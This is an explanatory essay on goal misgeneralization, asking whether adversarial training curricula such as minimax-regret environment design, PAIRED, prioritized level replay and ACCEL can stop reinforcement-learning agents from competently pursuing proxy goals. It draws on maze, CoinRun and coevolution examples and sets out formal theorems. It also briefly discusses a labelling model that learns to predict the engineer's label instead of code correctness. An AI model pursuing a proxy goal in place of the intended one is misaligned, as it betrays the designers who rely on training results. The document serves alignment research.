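# Can adversarial training curricula teach an agent the wrong goal?

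## Background: learned goals, co-evolving opponents and adversarial curricula

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by giving its actions numerical rewards and adjusting it to collect more reward. In an adversarial training curriculum, a second process, the adversary, chooses the situations in which the agent practises and keeps searching for ones the agent handles badly. Researchers have promoted such curricula mainly as a way to make agents learn faster and cope better with unfamiliar surroundings. More recently, researchers have proposed that these curricula can also correct a skilful agent that has learned the wrong goal.

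*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains the proposal with a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In nearly every training maze, the cheese is in the top-left corner. The designers want the mouse to go to the cheese and reward it only for that, but a mouse that always runs to the corner collects almost as much reward. The two behaviors differ only in the rare mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and ordinary training may include too few of these to affect what the mouse learns. An adversary could supply more of them by searching for mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned. If the mouse always runs to the corner, those are the mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary will keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it.

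This may not work as intended. In research since the 1990s on programs that evolve against each other, contests between a learner and a tester have gone wrong in several well-documented ways.

### Levels, return and regret

A level is one training situation, such as a particular maze with the cheese in a particular place. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes. The return is the total reward the agent collects in a level, with later rewards discounted to count for less. Regret is the best achievable return in a level minus the agent's return in that level.

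Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9. In one maze the mouse could reach the cheese on its fifth move, after four steps of delay, so the best achievable return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A mouse that visits the corner first and reaches the cheese on its fifteenth move gets 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23, so its regret is 0.66 − 0.23 = 0.43. A mouse that runs to the corner and stays there gets nothing, so its regret is 0.66. If the cheese is moved to the corner, the same mouse has zero regret, provided it takes the shortest path. If the cheese is walled off, its regret is also zero, because no policy could have done better.

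The walled-off maze shows why an adversary might search for levels with high regret instead of levels where the agent simply fails. If the adversary scored levels only by how little the agent earned, it could fill the curriculum with impossible mazes that teach the agent nothing. Scoring by regret rules out these mazes in theory, but the best achievable return is usually unknown in practice, so the adversary relies on an estimate.

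The true goal is the reward function the designers intend the agent to pursue, which for the mouse is "go to the cheese". A proxy goal is a different reward function that leads to nearly the same behaviour in most training levels, such as "go to the corner". A distinguishing level is one in which pursuing the proxy goal can reduce the agent's return under the true goal, and the distinguishing share is the fraction of training levels that are distinguishing.

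Domain randomization, the standard method, draws levels from a fixed distribution with no adversary, so the level generator determines the distinguishing share. If that share is one in a thousand, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses less than 0.001 of return per level on average, which imperfect training can easily miss. Regret-based environment design instead uses an adversary that keeps choosing levels with high estimated regret. This can raise the distinguishing share far above its natural rate, or lower it if the adversary chooses levels where the regret is of some other kind.

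### Skilful agents with the wrong goal

The corner-running mouse is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but acts as if pursuing a proxy goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. Its best-known case uses CoinRun, an arcade-style video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which earns 10 and ends the episode. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent in levels with the coin at a random accessible spot. It still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

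To distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from lacking skill, Langosco and colleagues counted an agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure, and one that reached the end of the level without the coin as a goal failure. Because even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, they also worked out how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would, so the coin may have slightly influenced even these agents.

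When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and a larger share helped further. This result makes curricula look promising as a remedy, because a small number of the right levels had a large effect. But it comes from one game, and as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, the experiment did not test any share between zero and 2%. The paper that reported the coin result also includes a less encouraging maze experiment. The researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the upper right corner of the maze, and enlarged that region step by step. The agents generalised better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though some training levels gave evidence against that proxy.

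To say that an agent learned the wrong goal is to make a claim about its behaviour. The CoinRun agent had two trained parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic still gave its highest estimate to the position just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor's proxy was roughly "move right" and the critic's was "get to the wall", so it would be hard to identify one wrong goal stored in the agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) likewise defines the phenomenon without requiring that the agent represent a goal internally or desire to pursue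 one.

Shah and colleagues give perhaps the clearest contrast between a wrong goal and incompetence. Their agent earns reward in a three-dimensional world for visiting coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the outset. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated as well as before but kept following the anti-expert, even though it could observe the penalties it received. Its competence made the outcome worse, because an agent that did nothing would usually have scored about zero.

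The reward in that experiment was correct throughout, since the agent earned it only for the right order. The paper's main point is that a correct reward does not ensure a correct goal. This distinguishes goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification, in which the designers write the wrong reward function and the agent scores well on it while doing something they did not want. A misgeneralizing agent instead scores badly on the reward that trained it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two can also occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the agent generalizes that goal in an undesired way.

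An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its training contains information about the true one. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent in a small grid world earns reward for collecting apples and loses reward when monsters catch it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn no reward themselves. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested on 200-step episodes. Later in these longer episodes, it had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. In training it had earned reward for apples and never for shields, but situations in which the difference mattered were too rare. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which did include periods without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200 steps.

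An agent has to be capable before it can misgeneralize in this way, and Langosco and colleagues list a training environment diverse enough to teach robust skills as one of the preconditions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a separate, biased model of what is rewarding. Improving only the first model makes the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. A curriculum that trained the mouse on every kind of maze but always left the cheese in the corner would have much the same effect.

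### Sorting networks and their parasites

The idea of letting tests adapt to the learner long predates environment design. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, applied it to sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of operations, each of which compares two elements of a list and swaps them if they are out of order. Networks that need fewer operations are better. For lists of sixteen elements, human designers had reduced the number from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

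Hillis first tried ordinary simulated evolution. A population of 65,536 candidate networks ran for up to 5,000 generations. In each generation the computer scored every network on a sample of test lists, kept the better half, and bred the next generation from it with some random mutation. The best resulting network needed 65 exchanges. Hillis gave two reasons why the search did no better. Populations settled on decent designs that they could not improve without first making them worse. Also, after a few generations nearly all viable networks passed most of the tests, so the tests did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones.

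So Hillis let the tests evolve too. Each member of a second population, the "parasites", was a set of 10 to 20 test lists. A parasite scored a point for every list that the network at the same place on a simulated grid failed to sort, which put the two populations in direct competition. When a flawed network design became widespread, parasites that exposed the flaw multiplied until the design lost its advantage. Runs with parasites went on for tens of thousands of generations without getting stuck, and the best network needed 61 exchanges, one more than the best network known at the time.

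Hillis called the results preliminary. Casas (2015) reasonably complains in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* that the article lacks proper measurements for comparing different versions of the algorithm. The improvement from 65 to 61 is the difference between two best results. The results were still enough to start the field of competitive coevolution, in which two or more populations evolve by competing with each other.

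Coevolution researchers soon had trouble measuring progress. In evolutionary computing, fitness is the score that decides which individuals reproduce, and in coevolution it depends on the current opponents. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, uses tennis to explain the appeal of relative scores, since wins are easy to count even when it is hard to write down what makes a good player. But a player who wins more matches this year may have improved or may have met weaker opponents. In coevolution, both populations may even be getting worse at different speeds. Rising fitness need not mean progress, because scores from different generations are not comparable.

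Hillis could test a sorting network exhaustively, which few problems allow. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list, and for sixteen elements there are only 65,536 such lists. According to Cartlidge, Hillis tested the best network of each generation on all of them and tracked the percentage it sorted.

Three failures from this literature come up again below. In cycling, competitors return to earlier strategies instead of improving overall, as in repeated rock-paper-scissors. In disengagement, one side wins or loses so completely that neither gets a learning signal. In focusing, which many authors call overspecialisation, competitors specialise in exploiting each other's narrow weaknesses and neglect everything else, like tennis players who learn to hit harder against slow opponents but never learn to place the ball.

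According to *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021), cycling is more likely where strategies beat one another in a circle, disengagement where the task favours one side, and focusing where success has several dimensions.

### From parasites to environment design

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge remark that the two populations can also be seen as learners and teachers, which makes the resemblance to environment design clear. The agent corresponds to the sorting networks, and the adversary's levels correspond to the parasites. A level scores well because the current policy does badly in it, and it loses its score once the policy improves. The agent's average return on the adversary's levels is therefore a relative measure, with the same ambiguity as Cartlidge's tennis results. If it stays flat for a long time, the agent may have stopped learning, or it may be improving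 as fast as the levels get harder.

One difference that affects how far the older findings carry over is that environment design usually trains a single agent. A population can contain several solutions at once; in Hillis's early runs, equally good kinds of sorting network each occupied their own area of the grid. A single neural network stores everything it learns in one set of parameters, so training on new levels can overwrite what it learned from old ones. This might make a single agent more likely than a population to relapse into an old habit, but that is an inference, and no experiment in the coevolution literature settles it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a hybrid method for two-player games that trains one student against a population of co-players, with a separate store of high-regret levels for each co-player.

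The learning mechanism differs too. Evolution by selection depends on differences between individuals, so it cannot work when they all score the same. Environment design typically trains its agent with gradient methods, which compare the agent's own attempts and shift its parameters towards actions that turned out better than expected. These methods need variation between attempts. A mouse that never reaches the cheese provides no signal about which actions are better, and one that always takes the shortest path has nothing left to correct. Disengagement can therefore occur in both settings, but with slightly different triggers.

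For questions about goals, the most important difference is the reward. In a tennis population, being good means beating whoever is around. In environment design, the designers fix the reward function and the adversary chooses only the level, so it can move the cheese but not change the reward for reaching it. Hillis's networks also faced a fixed standard, since whether a list is sorted does not depend on the opponent. With a fixed reward, designers can set aside a batch of levels, measure return on it throughout training, and compare the numbers over time, which most coevolution researchers could not do. The reward also favours the true goal in every level that distinguishes it from other goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they assume the reward is reliable in such levels, and they warn that real reward functions may be wrong in precisely these rare cases.

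So a failure known from coevolution becomes a failure of goal learning only if three conditions hold.

Evidence that this occurs in environment design may be a proof, a measurement, or only an analogy with evolving populations. An analogy is weaker evidence where a single learner, gradient training or an outside reward changes the mechanism.

An adversary can cycle without reducing training on levels that separate the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of running to the corner. For example, if it alternates forever between cheese on the left and cheese on the right, nearly all of its levels still penalise running to the corner. If it instead produces only long, winding mazes with the cheese in the corner, it removes that penalty.

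The resulting agent has learned the wrong goal if it competently pursues something other than the intended one. An example is a mouse that runs smoothly past the cheese on its way to the corner. A mouse that bumps into walls whenever the cheese moves has been badly trained, but it has no clear wrong goal.

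## When the wrong goal can survive training

To judge whether a curriculum can teach the wrong goal, its designers first have to specify the true goal, a plausible proxy goal, and the levels that separate the two. This is easy for the cheese-seeking mouse but harder in another environment that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, where the mouse earns reward for opening chests and uses up one key on each. A plausible proxy goal is to collect keys as well as open chests. In mazes with three keys and ten chests, a mouse that gathers every key does nearly the right thing, because it will need them all. With ten keys and three chests, the same mouse takes long detours for keys it cannot use. How much this hurts performance depends on the layout of each maze, so the researchers classified mazes approximately, by counting keys and chests.

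Each proxy goal also has its own separating levels. If the cheese always lies on a dish during training, "go to the dish" is a second proxy goal. A maze with the cheese and the dish together in the middle exposes a mouse that runs to the corner, but not one that runs to the dish.

### Two kinds of level

The formal setting assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so its policy can differ from level to level. Both goals are scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1. Where moves or outcomes are random, "return" means the average return.

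A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such a level never penalises a policy for pursuing the proxy goal perfectly. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, as are mazes where walls cut the cheese off completely.

A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible. In the example maze from the background section, the best return was 0.66 and a mouse that stayed in the corner got 0, so the maze is C-distinguishing for C = 0.5 but not for C = 0.8.

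The words "at least one" matter because a proxy goal may not determine everything the agent does. A mouse that reaches the corner has met the goal "go to the corner", whether it then sits still or carries on to the cheese. If walls cut off the corner, every policy is equally good at the proxy goal, including one that avoids the cheese, so the maze counts as distinguishing. For this reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing. When C is above zero, some levels belong to neither class, because pursuing the proxy goal there loses some reward on the true goal, but never more than C.

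A large C is realistic for the mouse. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.999 and stopped each episode after 128 steps, so cheese the mouse could reach in time was worth at least 0.88. A mouse that never collected it lost more than 0.8.

Finally, the setup includes a shift between training and deployment. In training, a fraction α of levels are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, a larger fraction β are C-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

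### Theorem 1: rare levels may not be enough

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels, but never perfectly. Let the optimisation error ε be how far the trained policy's average return in training may fall below the best possible.

**Theorem 1.** If α ≤ ε, some policy achieves a training return within ε of the best, is exactly optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and loses more than βC of the true return there.

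We can prove this by building the policy one level at a time. In each C-distinguishing level, it follows a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than C. The definition guarantees that such a policy exists. In every other level, it can follow any proxy-optimal policy. Because the agent sees which level it is in, these pieces form a single policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in every level.

In training, it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels. It loses at most 1 in each of the others, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Therefore:

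training loss ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α ≤ ε

In deployment, it loses more than C in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere:

deployment loss > (1 − β) × 0 + β × C = βC

If α = ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.01 of return in training but more than 0.72 in deployment. Someone watching the training curve would have little reason to suspect a problem.

Raising α above ε helps but does not completely remove the problem. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a policy that lost 0.8 in every distinguishing level would lose 0.08 in training, too much for it to count as near-optimal. But a policy could still pursue the proxy goal in one out of eight distinguishing levels, because its training loss would be 0.1 × 1/8 × 0.8 = 0.01, which is within ε. Those levels could be all the mazes with the cheese in one region. If deployment consisted mostly of such mazes, the mouse would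 fail nearly as badly as before. The variety of the distinguishing levels therefore matters as well as their number.

ε depends on the network, the learning algorithm and the length of training, so nobody sets it directly. Designers usually cannot measure it either, because they do not know the best achievable return. Longer training should reduce ε, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer runs made domain randomization only slightly more robust.

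*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a parallel result about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly. It considers a training goal and a second goal that have exactly the same optimal policies throughout training but very different ones in some new situations. It proves that if a training method may output any optimal agent, it may output one that pursues the second goal in those situations. This roughly corresponds to α = 0 with perfect optimisation. Theorem 1 shows that if optimisation is imperfect, a few distinguishing levels do not remove the risk.

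### Theorem 2: what minimax regret rules out

A minimax regret policy minimizes its worst regret over all levels. Suppose training finds a policy whose worst regret is within ε of that minimum.

**Theorem 2.** Such a policy loses at most ε of the true return under any distribution over the level space, whatever α and β are.

The proof relies on the agent seeing the level, which lets one policy combine the best behaviour for every level and have zero regret everywhere. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every level. Its average regret over any deployment distribution is then also at most ε. This average equals the return lost in deployment, because a policy that is best in each level is also best for the whole distribution.

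With ε = 0.01, the loss in deployment is at most 0.01, whereas Theorem 1 allowed a loss of more than 0.72. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of minimax regret, because ε measures different things in the two theorems. In ordinary training it is an average, so a policy with ε = 0.01 can fail completely in one level out of a hundred. In Theorem 2 it limits the regret in every level, which is much harder to achieve, and the theorem doesn't show how much training that would take.

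The proof does not depend on what the proxy goal is, so the guarantee covers every proxy goal, including those nobody has thought of. This is the main attraction of the approach. But the guarantee limits only how much return the agent loses. A mouse could still take a ten-step detour through the corner on its way to the cheese, because with a discount factor of 0.999 the detour reduces its return by slightly less than 0.01.

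Abdel Sadek and colleagues also give a converse, as Corollary 3. If a policy is within ε of optimal under every possible distribution of levels, its worst regret must be within ε of the minimum. This is because some distributions put all their weight on a single level, and being within ε of optimal under each of those means having regret of at most ε in each level.

So a designer who wants protection against every possible shift needs a near-minimax-regret policy. Domain randomization could in principle produce such a policy, so the corollary does not make an adversary necessary. The corollary also does not apply to a designer who cares about only one known deployment distribution.

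### An adversary that misses the worst level

Theorem 2 assumes an adversary that always finds the distribution of levels with the highest regret. Suppose instead that, for every policy, the adversary finds levels whose regret is within η of the highest. If training brings the agent within ε of the best result achievable against this adversary, the loss in deployment is at most ε + η. A policy with zero regret everywhere was available, so the agent's regret on the levels it faces is at most ε, and its regret on the worst level is at most η higher.

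The guarantee therefore weakens linearly. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.05, the agent can lose at most 0.06. The bound is useful only if η is small for every policy, including the one that runs to the corner. An adversary that can never move the cheese finds no regret in a mouse that is expert at running to the corner, even though that mouse's regret is 0.88 or more in some mazes. For this adversary, η is at least 0.88, so the bound is nearly useless.

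Another version of the result requires the adversary to do well only against the policy that training reaches, but training must end at an approximate equilibrium. This means the agent is within ε of its best response to the adversary's levels, and the adversary is within δ of its best response to the agent's policy. The loss is then at most ε + δ.

### Where the assumptions enter

*The adversary can reach distinguishing levels.* Theorem 2 covers only situations inside the level space, so it offers no protection where deployment has features the simulator cannot represent. Levels inside the space can also be out of the adversary's reach. An adversary that only replays levels from the original generator can use a distinguishing level only if the generator produces one. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing and the generator supplies 256 at a time, the first will take about 390 batches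 on average. An adversary that edits levels can escape this limit, but only if its edits can move the cheese as well as the walls. When distinguishing levels are out of reach, η becomes large.

*The reward is right in those levels.* Both theorems measure loss against the reward function used in training. If that function also rewards the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, a minimax regret policy will pursue the wrong reward. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI system that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. It might learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's label, which differ only when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to detect. An adversary that found such code would not help, because the engineer would label it wrongly.

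*Regret is known.* If every estimate the adversary uses is within 0.05 of the true regret, the level with the highest estimate has a true regret within 0.10 of the maximum, so η is at most 0.10. Larger errors can do much more damage. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that commonly used estimates correlate with the agent's success rate and not with regret, so adversaries tend to choose levels that the agent already solves. A mouse that runs to the corner already solves the mazes with the cheese in the corner, so a bad enough estimator could lower the distinguishing share. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates still fail to identify challenging levels, and they propose a better one.

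*Training converges.* Theorem 2 describes a policy that has nearly minimised its worst regret, but does not show that training will find one. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that a finite game between agent and adversary always has an equilibrium, but training is not guaranteed to reach it. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that convergence is unlikely when both the agent and the level generator are neural networks.

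Monette and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. Their adversary assigns a probability to each level in a fixed set and adjusts these probabilities step by step, with a bonus for spreading them across levels. The agent learns much more slowly than the adversary. They prove that, under some technical conditions, this procedure finds a local solution, a point where neither side can gain much from small changes. In their experiments, they relaxed some of these conditions because doing so improved performance.

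Theorem 2 requires more than a local solution. A mouse that always stays in the corner and almost never finds the cheese might be at a local solution, since small changes to its behaviour would bring almost no extra reward, but its worst regret would still be high. The spreading bonus also draws the adversary away from the very worst levels. The resulting shortfall in regret can be as large as the weight on the bonus times the natural logarithm of the number of levels. With a weight of 0.01 and 4,096 levels, that is about 0.08.

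### Theorem 3: when the agent cannot see the level

The proof of Theorem 2 depends most on the assumption that the agent sees the level, which allows one policy to be optimal in every level. Beukman and colleagues use T-shaped mazes to show what happens without this assumption. The goal is at the end of either the left or the right arm, and the agent cannot see which. It earns 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. A policy that always turns left earns 1 in one maze and −1 in the other. Choosing at random earns 0 on average, so it has a regret of 1 in both mazes, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. This regret is called irreducible because it comes from missing information, which more training cannot supply.

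Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee to such cases. For any distribution of levels, let A be the average of the best returns achievable in each level taken alone, and let B be the best average return that any single policy achieves across the distribution. Both are limited to policies that the agent can carry out given what it sees. A and B are equal when the agent sees the level. Otherwise A can be larger, and the difference A − B is the distribution's irreducible regret.

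If a policy's average return is V, its average regret is A − V, which splits into two parts:

A − V = (B − V) + (A − B)

The policy's regret is the return it loses compared with the best available policy, plus the irreducible regret.

Now let m be the smallest worst regret that any available policy can achieve. A policy within ε of this has an average regret of at most m + ε in deployment. Subtracting the irreducible regret of the deployment distribution gives the bound on lost return:

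deployment loss ≤ ε + g, where g = m − (irreducible regret in deployment)

**Theorem 3.** Under partial observability, a policy within ε of minimax regret loses at most ε + g in deployment.

The quantity g is the irreducible regret gap. When the agent always sees the level, g is zero and the result reduces to Theorem 2. g is large when the level space contains some very uncertain situations but deployment consists mainly of situations where the agent has all the information it needs.

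The wrong goal can survive inside this gap. Suppose the correct arm in each T-shaped maze is now worth 0.6 and the wrong arm nothing. Choosing at random earns 0.3 on average and leaves a regret of 0.3 in each maze, so m = 0.3. Suppose also that the level space includes ordinary cheese mazes that the agent sees in full, and that deployment consists only of those. Their irreducible regret is zero, so g = 0.3. With ε = 0.01, the agent may lose up to 0.31 in deployment, compared with 0.01 under Theorem 2.

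If each step of delay multiplies the value of the cheese by 0.9, cheese that takes thirteen moves to reach is worth 0.28. A mouse could choose at random in the T-shaped mazes, behave perfectly in ordinary mazes with nearby cheese, and run to the corner whenever the cheese is at least thirteen moves away, and its regret would never exceed 0.3. It would therefore be following an exact minimax regret policy, even though it competently pursues the wrong goal when the cheese is far away.

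The gap is even wider in the original T-shaped mazes. Random choice there leaves a regret of 1, while Beukman and colleagues' ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so a policy could fail every ordinary maze and still satisfy the minimax regret criterion. An adversary that keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes can also stop the agent from learning. To address this, Beukman and colleagues propose holding the agent's behaviour fixed in the situations that arise in the highest-regret levels, then minimising the worst regret over the remaining levels, and repeating this until no levels are left. Designers could also narrow the gap by giving the agent the missing information, or by leaving out uncertain levels that will never occur in deployment.

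### Possible policies and likely ones

All three theorems concern which policies an objective permits. Theorem 1 shows that some near-optimal policy pursues the proxy goal, but many others do at least as well by pursuing the true goal. The theorem does not give the probability that training finds either kind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterise the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model the learning algorithm's tendencies.

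One of their experiments shows how much those tendencies matter. In the maze with a dish, the agent received the positions of the cheese and the dish in separate input layers. When each had one layer, even domain randomization was fairly robust with a small share of distinguishing levels. When the researchers repeated the dish's position in several identical layers, domain randomization was much more likely to produce an agent that pursued the dish. The extra layers added no information and left the reward unchanged, but they made the dish easier for the agent to learn as a goal.

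Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied these tendencies more systematically. They trained over 100 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, often followed by a second round of training on a different object. Then they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Training had not determined which object the agents should choose, but their choices were fairly consistent. A simple ranking of objects, fitted to each agent's choices, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting.

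Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour, so an agent trained to find a red cross would tend to prefer crosses of other colours to red objects of other shapes. Preferences from the first round of training persisted after the second, even for features the second object lacked. If a feature appeared in both rounds, the agent valued it more and learned less about any new features.

This suggests that plausible proxy goals are those that use a conspicuous feature or that the agent meets early. It also suggests that a mouse that learned to run to the corner may keep some of that habit after the adversary starts moving the cheese. However, Brown and Young changed the rewarded object between rounds, which an adversary in environment design cannot do. They also used one type of network and one learning algorithm, and trained each agent only once.

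### The distinguishing share in a changing curriculum

Given Theorem 1, the distinguishing share is the natural quantity to track. Under domain randomization it equals α, but under an adversary it changes throughout training, so designers have to measure it on the levels the agent trains on. In most of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' grid-world runs, the adversary raised the share above its natural rate.

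Measuring the share of distinguishing levels requires a named proxy goal and a practical test for each level. For the corner-running mouse, the researchers checked whether the cheese was outside the corner. This test slightly overstates the share, because the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 7% of the mazes from their distinguishing generator. The adversaries they tested quickly dropped such mazes.

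The theorem concerns a policy that is near-optimal for one fixed distribution, but an adversary's distribution depends on the agent and keeps changing. For a changing curriculum, the rule that the wrong goal can survive whenever the current share is smaller than ε is therefore only a heuristic. Averaging the share over the whole run can be misleading. If the share is 10% in the first half and zero in the second, the average is 5%, even though nothing penalised the proxy goal in the second half. Looking only at recent levels ignores whatever the agent has retained from earlier ones.

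A falling share of distinguishing levels can be a good sign. Once the mouse reliably goes to the cheese, mazes with the cheese outside the corner no longer produce high regret, so the adversary has no reason to favour them. Designers can tell this apart from failure if their held-out test levels include distinguishing ones. If the share is low but the agent's return on those test levels is high, the agent has probably learned the right goal. If both are low, the agent still needs to train on distinguishing levels and is not getting enough of them.

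## Building the adversary and choosing its score

The distinguishing share can rise or fall during training, depending on which levels the adversary can produce and how it scores them. Three designs, PAIRED, prioritized level replay and ACCEL, recur throughout this research. All three aim for high regret, so each needs a substitute for the best achievable return.

### PAIRED: a second agent as the yardstick

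*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, which trains three neural networks together. A generator builds a level, for example by placing the walls, the start and the cheese one at a time. Two agents then play it. The protagonist is the agent the designers care about, and the antagonist's return stands in for the best achievable one:

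PAIRED score = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

Each agent learns to raise its own return, and the generator learns to raise the score. Impossible mazes score zero because neither agent earns anything in them. Once the protagonist masters the simple mazes, the generator has to build harder ones where the antagonist still does better than the protagonist.

The score also equals the protagonist's regret minus the antagonist's regret, because the best achievable return cancels out. Any failing that the two agents share cancels out too. If both mice run to the corner, moving the cheese lowers their returns equally, so the generator gets no reward for moving it. For the generator to be rewarded, the antagonist would first have to learn to follow the cheese, but it trains on the same mazes as the protagonist.

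Mead and colleagues saw a similar problem in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most randomly generated mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only path to the goal. Agents trained with PAIRED did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key. The researchers' explanation is that the antagonist had not learned to use keys either, so the generator got no reward for building mazes that needed one. Using a key is a skill, not a goal, but if both agents learned the same wrong goal, the generator would likewise get no reward for building levels that distinguish it from the right one.

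PAIRED's generator can in principle produce any level its building tools allow, including levels that random placement would almost never produce. But it is hard to train, because it receives a single score after placing dozens of pieces, with no indication of how each piece affected that score. Its levels also tend to lack variety. Mead and colleagues tested a generator of this kind in ordinary mazes, with a different score in place of the antagonist. Agents trained on its levels succeeded in 34% of their attempts at the test mazes, compared with 76% for agents trained with domain randomization.

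### Prioritized level replay: keeping the best of a random supply

Prioritized level replay does not train a generator. It draws levels from a random one and keeps those that seem worth practising. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) presented the "robust" version, which repeats the following loop:

1. *Sample.* With a fixed probability, often one half, the program draws new random levels. Otherwise it skips to step 4.
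2. *Score.* The agent plays the new levels and the program scores them, but the agent does not learn from these attempts.
3. *Store.* A new level enters the level buffer if its score is high enough, and pushes out the lowest-scoring level if the buffer is full.
4. *Replay.* The program draws levels from the buffer, trains the agent on them and updates their scores.

The original version also trains the agent during step 2, which turns out to matter for goals.

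Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, give the usual rule for step 4. A stored level's chance of replay is

(1 − ρ) × rank^(−1/β) / (sum of rank^(−1/β) over the buffer) + ρ × (the level's share of total staleness)

The highest-scoring level has rank 1. Staleness is the time since a level was last replayed, and ρ sets its weight. Including staleness gives old levels a chance to have their scores updated.

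Only the order of the scores affects the first term. The temperature β determines how strongly the top ranks dominate. With 1,000 stored levels, the top one takes about 87% of the score-based draws at β = 0.3, 13% at β = 1 and 0.4% at β = 4. At a low temperature, a few levels that are wrongly scored too high can take over the curriculum. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) reports that temperatures of 2 and 4, well above the usual range, worked better for replaying thousands of recorded traffic scenes.

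This adversary can choose only from the levels its source supplies. In the driving simulator, each scene is an identification number in a data set, so the adversary can choose among the recorded scenes but cannot alter them. With a random generator, this limit becomes more restrictive as levels get larger. When Mead and colleagues enlarged the training mazes from 17 to 21 squares across, the success rate of agents trained with level replay on the key-and-door tests fell from 77% to 43%, because a randomly placed key and door mattered in fewer of the mazes. With the researchers' own learned generator, which fills in the maze piece by piece as the agent explores, the success rate was 78% with the smaller mazes and 80% with the larger ones, but training took about four times as long.

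### ACCEL: editing what already works

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) adds editing to this loop. After its method, ACCEL, trains the agent on a replayed level, it makes random changes to that level, such as adding or removing walls, so the levels mutate as Hillis's parasites did. The agent then plays the edited version without learning from it, and the program stores the new level if the level scores well.

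ACCEL can reach any level that a chain of edits can produce, provided each intermediate level scores well enough to stay in the buffer. This works best where difficulty can rise in small steps. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto storage spots, Mead and colleagues included an edit that added or removed a box together with its spot. ACCEL's agents solved 51% of the test puzzles, compared with 36% for agents trained by level replay with the same scoring rule.

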